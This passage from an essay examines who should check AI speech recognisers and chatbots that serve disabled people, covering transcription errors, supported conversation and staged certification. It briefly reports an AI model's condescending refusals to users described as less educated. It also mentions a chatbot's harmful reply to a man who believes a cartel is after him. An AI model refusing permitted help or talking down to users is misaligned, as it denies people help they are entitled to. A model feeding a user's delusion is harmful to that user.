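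The argument is weakest for the text message. The man who dictated a message about lunch could send his wife the recording instead, and she could ask him what he meant. Paying people to listen to private messages would be expensive, and he might reasonably object. The developer should still take cheaper steps, such as testing its recogniser on aphasic speech and offering to read each message aloud before he sends it.

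All four premises hold for the medical note. A doctor who hears "Can't have penicillin. Rash" can confirm the allergy in a few seconds while the patient is still in the room. The clinic only has to check details that could cause serious harm if wrong. The patient cannot choose a different recogniser and may not know that the clinic uses one. Most of the duty to check falls on the clinic because the developer has never met the patient, but the developer can help by making a product that keeps the recording until somebody has checked the note.

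Suppose a man with aphasia applies for benefits and tells an interviewer that he can't climb stairs, but the agency's software transcribes "can't" as "can" and the agency refuses his claim. To correct the error, he would have to work out from the refusal letter that the software had missed one sound, and he cannot take his claim to another agency. The agency should therefore compare the transcript with the recording whenever it refuses a claim. If it refuses 3,000 claims a year and each comparison takes 20 minutes (invented numbers), the work takes 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one employee's working year. The agency should also review awards that are lower than the person claimed, since an error can reduce a payment.

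People who stutter, or who have dysarthria alone, can usually find the mistakes in a transcript, so under this argument providers have no special duty to find them. Correcting the mistakes still takes effort, which is a separate reason for developers to lower the error rate.

### When protection becomes control

A provider that accepts this argument might protect people by restricting what they can do. Claude's condescending refusals to users described as less educated were one example. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports others from a study of 45 older adults with cognitive impairment who used health apps, memory trainers and companion chatbots. One man with mild impairment could not change the time of a reminder because the app required a second person's face recognition. Another said he had to consult his family about things he could decide himself.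 "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A woman complained that the accessibility features had become barriers because they added steps to tasks she could already do and involved other people.

Nearly all the participants with mild impairment described conflicts like these, but accounts of people with severe impairment hardly mentioned them. The researchers learned about all 11 people with severe impairment from doctors and relatives rather than from direct interviews, so the lack of reported conflicts doesn't establish that strong protection suits them. One of these carers said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn that people may stop objecting because they have lost the ability to object. Some may also be content. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him.

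Providers can avoid much of this conflict by checking the system's output without restricting the user. For example, they can compare a transcript with its recording without stopping anyone from doing anything. If a man can't move his reminder until a relative shows their face, the provider is restricting him without checking the software.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of Risk* (Tanis and Lewis, 2020) applies an idea from the disability rights movement to AI. The dignity of risk is the freedom to weigh risks and benefits for oneself, even when other people think the resulting choice is unwise. A person with a cognitive disability might decide to share recordings of their voice to get a speech recogniser that understands them, despite the loss of privacy.

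People can choose a risk only if they know about it, and the man whose phone added a mixing bowl to his message did not choose to risk invented text. The dignity of risk is therefore a reason to tell users, in a form they can understand, how often a system fails for people like them, and to let them decline extra help. It is a much weaker objection to checking the penicillin note, because the patient wants the note to be accurate and checking it takes no choice away from her.

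The man who believes a cartel is after him is a harder case because he may welcome the harmful reply, and any effective check would then override his wishes. Whether that is justified depends on how much danger he is in and whether he can understand and weigh the decision at the time.

### Working out who needs more checking

To do more checking for users who can do less of it themselves, a provider seems to need to know who they are. It could try to infer aphasia from a person's voice, but that would create medical information that the person never agreed to share and that an employer or insurer might misuse. The Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto notes that many disabled people choose not to disclose a disability, which also makes it hard to audit how well systems serve them.

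The inference would often be wrong too. About 1% of people in the United States have aphasia. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 9 with aphasia and about 50 without it, so only about 15% of those flagged would have aphasia. A wrong flag matters little if the app just offers to read a message aloud, but it matters a great deal if the app starts asking for a relative's permission.

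Providers usually don't need to know a user's diagnosis. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, recommends collecting data on specific functional challenges instead of on disability as an identity. An app could, for example, ask every new user whether they want text read aloud, more time to speak or pictures beside the words. A clinic could confirm every patient's allergies aloud, which would protect people with aphasia without singling them out. Developers can measure error rates using recordings from volunteers who have disclosed a condition. However, users who don't realise they need help won't select the setting that offers it.

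### When an imperfect tool is better than none

More checking costs money, and a company that has to pay for it might stop serving the people who need its product. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, writes code and papers with a heavily customised dictation system. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people* (2024), she says she would have no career without speech-to-text software. The Czech teenager in the previous section found a recogniser useful even though it got more than half of the characters wrong.

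How useful a faulty tool is depends on how bad its mistakes are. Suppose each correct message is worth 1 to the user, each wrong message that goes uncorrected costs k, and r is the share that stay wrong. The tool is better than nothing if

1 − r > r × k, or k < (1 − r) / r

For the worst-served invented user, r is 15.8%, so the tool is worth having if an uncorrected mistake does less than about 5.3 times as much harm as a correct message does good. That is probably true of texts between friends but unlikely to be true of allergy records, where one mistake could kill someone and a correct entry typed by software is only slightly more convenient than one typed by a doctor.

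The objection is therefore a strong argument against banning poor tools or withholding them until they are nearly perfect, particularly for people who have no other way to communicate. It doesn't justify using the same tool unchecked in a clinic. Saphra's example is also a limited guide to other users, since she is an expert who has adapted the software to her own work.

### Whose knowledge sets the standard

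In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to treating disabled people as "passive objects of protection". They draw on crip theory, a branch of disability studies that challenges the idea that there is one normal way for people to function. Its name comes from a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed. They ask developers to treat disabled people's knowledge as expertise and to recognise the work disabled people already do to make technology usable.

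If providers have a duty to check their systems, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and a checker without the disability may get that wrong. Tang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China in which fewer than 10% could fully understand the sign-language interpretation on television. Hearing interpreters usually follow Chinese grammar when they sign, so a hearing checker might approve signing that most deaf viewers find hard to follow. Similarly, many navigation systems guide blind people along the widest open space, although blind people often use objects along the way to tell where they are.

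People who stutter disagreed with the labels on more than 25% of the clips in a widely used dataset of stuttered speech. They paid attention to breathing, tone and speed, while other annotators tended to follow fixed rules or listen only for audible signs. Even professionals disagree about where a stutter begins and ends, so this doesn't settle who was right about each clip. But a system's good score may mean little to people who stutter if the developer trained and tested it on labels they would dispute.

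Preferences also vary between groups, so a provider has to ask its users what kind of transcript they want. Many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep their repetitions, but all six people with aphasia Mei and colleagues asked preferred a cleaned-up transcript.

Lived experience helps less in deciding whether a particular output is wrong. A blind person knows better than a sighted developer that confusing pears with peaches can be dangerous, but that knowledge doesn't help them tell which fruit is in the tin. Affected users should therefore decide which errors matter most, and someone with access to the source should look for those errors.

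User feedback alone can also set the standard too low. Tang and colleagues cite the deaf scholar De Meulder, who points out that many deaf people have put up with poor interpreters all their lives and may see signing avatars as one more style to get used to. Tang and colleagues recommend evaluation by teams with varied expertise in realistic settings, such as watching the news.

The four authors acknowledge that only one of them stutters and none is deaf or blind, and that not all disabled people want to be called "crip". Their three case studies cover deafness, blindness and stuttering, so they do not address what to do when a disability affects a person's ability to understand the output.

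### Supported conversation

Speech therapists have long dealt with that problem in ordinary conversation. Supported Conversation for Adults with Aphasia, a method from the Aphasia Institute in Toronto, trains the conversation partner. It starts from the idea that people with aphasia "know more than they can say". *Creating opportunities to communicate and connect in a global pandemic* explains that the method's creator, Aura Kagan, argued that success depends on both people's skill and on resources such as pictures. Training the partner is therefore as important as training the person with aphasia.

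The partner begins by acknowledging the person's competence. People with aphasia may avoid conversation because they expect others to think them incompetent, so the partner uses a natural tone of voice, chooses adult topics and makes clear that the difficulty is with language. The partner then helps the person show what they know. *Exploring supported conversation with familial caregivers of persons with dementia* divides this help into getting the message in, getting the message out and verifying it.

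The case of the woman in an earlier section whose doctor had taken her off her tablets can illustrate these steps. She had managed to say "tablets", "stop", "doctor" and "Monday".

- **Message in:** Her daughter asks one short question at a time and supports it with gestures or written words. She might hold up the tablets, write "STOP" and "KEEP TAKING" on separate cards, and ask which the doctor said.
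- **Message out:** The woman needs a way to answer that doesn't depend on producing a sentence. She can point to a card, nod, draw or find Monday on a calendar, and her daughter gives her time to do it.
- **Verifying:** The daughter repeats what she has understood, "The doctor told you on Monday to stop the tablets," and waits for a yes or no. She could then ask, "So you should take one tonight?" If her mother says yes to that as well, she may be agreeing out of habit, and the daughter should try again or call the doctor.

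The woman's daughter asks questions that separate the possible meanings, so the woman has to understand only one difference at a time, whereas the communication aid gives her a list of full sentences. An app could do what the daughter does by showing a picture of someone taking a tablet beside a picture of a tablet crossed out.

*Training Volunteers as Conversation Partners Using "Supported Conversation for Adults With Aphasia"* (Kagan, Black and colleagues, 2001) reports a controlled trial of the method. Twenty volunteers received the training, and another 20 only spent time with people with aphasia. The trained volunteers scored higher for acknowledging and revealing their partners' competence. Their partners also scored higher for social skills and for exchanging messages, although they had received no training.

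Later research broadly supports training conversation partners. *Better Conversations With Developmental Language Disorder* describes two systematic reviews, covering 56 studies, which concluded that such training makes partners better at helping people with aphasia communicate. There was too little evidence to conclude the same for people whose aphasia had just begun, who are often in hospital. Most studies also described their training too vaguely for others to repeat it.

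The trial is good evidence that training improves conversations, but its ratings covered how well people communicated, not how often the verified message was what the person meant. Supported conversation is therefore a promising model for checking AI output, but how often it would catch errors is unknown. The training may be short enough for clinics to adopt. *Efficacy of online communication partner training package for student healthcare professionals* describes a package made up of a 50-minute online module and a one-hour workshop.

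### When the helper speaks for the person

The same techniques can help people make decisions. In supported decision-making, a supporter explains the options, helps the person weigh them and makes sure that others understand the answer, but the person decides, whereas in substituted decision-making somebody else decides for them. *Improving Care for People With Aphasia* reports that healthcare staff often leave people with aphasia out of decisions about their own care, even though many of these patients have intact cognitive and social abilities.

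Carers who set out to support a patient can end up deciding for them without meaning to. In Meng and colleagues' study, an app prompted one man to show its advice to his daughter, who read it and told him what to do. A carer said of another patient, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." These arrangements may prevent harm, and some patients may need them, but the carers are checking whether the output makes sense to them, not whether it is what the patient wants.

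A helper can also replace what the person meant with what the helper expected, just as a recogniser writes the expected phrase. If the woman always takes her tablets, her daughter may hear "tablets, stop" as a question about when the packet runs out. A more serious case is facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies a non-speaking person's hand or arm as they type. When researchers showed the helper and the typist different pictures, the typed answers named what the helper had seen. The helpers had believed that the words were the other person's.

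Supported conversation gives the person more control over the answer, but it needs safeguards too. A clinic could record the patient's own words beside the interpretation, so that a later reader sees both "Can't have penicillin. Rash" and "allergic to penicillin". Before major surgery, it would be sensible to have a second helper who doesn't know the first one's conclusion repeat the important questions, though this would be excessive for a message about lunch.

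### Comparing the arrangements

Providers could divide the checking in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by affected groups before release | Finds common failures before they harm anyone | Rare errors, and users unlike the testers |
| Independent sampling of outputs after release | Finds errors that nobody reported | Corrects only the outputs in the sample |
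| A human on request | Can correct one person's error quickly | Errors that the user hasn't noticed |
| Staged, reversible certification | Limits how many people a bad system reaches | Takes time, and depends on someone counting errors |

Testing before release works best if the testers help decide what to test. In Tang and colleagues' work on speech data, people who stutter chose unscripted conversations and voice commands because they commonly use speech technology in those situations. But small tests miss rare errors. *Careless Whisper* found invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia. If invented text occurs independently at that rate, a test needs about 175 segments for a 95% chance of including at least one case. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 segments, it needs about 3,000. Somebody also has to compare the transcripts with the speech, since the testers may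 not notice invented text.

Testing by group can fail people who don't fit any group. In an abstract for the *ACM ASSETS 2019 Workshop on AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, the inclusive-design researcher Jutta Treviranus argues that data from the majority will always overwhelm the needs of very small minorities and of people who are unlike anyone else. A system could do well on average for people with aphasia and for people with dysarthria, and still fail someone who has both.

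Independent sampling continues after release, so it can reveal when an update has made a system worse. An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to overlook bad results, but needs users' consent to examine their recordings. Auditors can use sampling to measure a problem and persuade the developer to fix it, but they would be very unlikely to catch the one medical note that says "can" instead of "can't".

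A person should confirm important details in an AI system's output by default, as the doctor can with the allergy, because users won't ask for help with an error they haven't noticed. Human help on request might still be what disabled users value most when they do suspect a mistake, and Tang and colleagues want such help to be available where AI systems fall short.

Garcia and colleagues propose staged, reversible certification for chatbots in psychiatry, which they call Dynamic Contextual Certification. A regulator or other body would certify each combination of a use and a context, instead of declaring a chatbot safe in general. The process has four phases:

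1. **Pilot.** Clinicians closely supervise the chatbot in a low-risk setting, such as supporting therapy for mild depression. They keep logs of conversations and look for the points where patients' interpretations begin to conflict with the treatment.
2. **Expansion.** Trained overseers test it with similar groups, such as people who have both depression and anxiety. Success with mild anxiety would not justify using it for psychosis.
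3. **Conditional general use.** The provider can offer it more widely, but only for the combinations that have passed, and has to keep records that investigators can examine after a failure, much like an aircraft's flight recorder.
4. **Continuous monitoring.** A substantial update or a new group of users triggers another evaluation. The certifier can withdraw approval for one use, as a regulator can for a drug.

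The same approach would suit speech recognition. A recogniser might qualify for text messages by people with mild anomic aphasia long before it qualified for medical notes about people with global aphasia.

Garcia and colleagues do not say how many errors should stop a system from advancing or make it go back. They also leave open how to organise the institutions involved, and how to assess and repair a model after a failure when nobody fully understands how it works.

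Another difficulty is that the proposal relies partly on patient feedback. The early phases involve people with mild conditions, who are more likely to notice and report a bad reply. As the chatbot reaches people with psychosis, complaints may fall because patients agree with its mistakes. A certifier therefore couldn't rely on complaint counts and would need clinicians to read a random sample of conversations at every phase.

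Caution also harms the people who have to wait. Garcia and colleagues report that some rural parts of the United States have more than 30,000 patients for each psychiatrist. They argue that rare but severe harm still justifies strong precautions, and that a few bad failures could make many people distrust medical care for years. Their argument supports starting with low-risk uses, but it doesn't show how long the later phases should take. A full assessment would also count the harm to people who went without help during those phases.

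Developers also replace their models so often that a year-long trial might outlast the version it tests. To keep up, a certifier could run the same recordings and test conversations through every new version, and repeat the trial with patients only if the results changed. That would be much faster but would miss any new failure that the old test cases did not cover.
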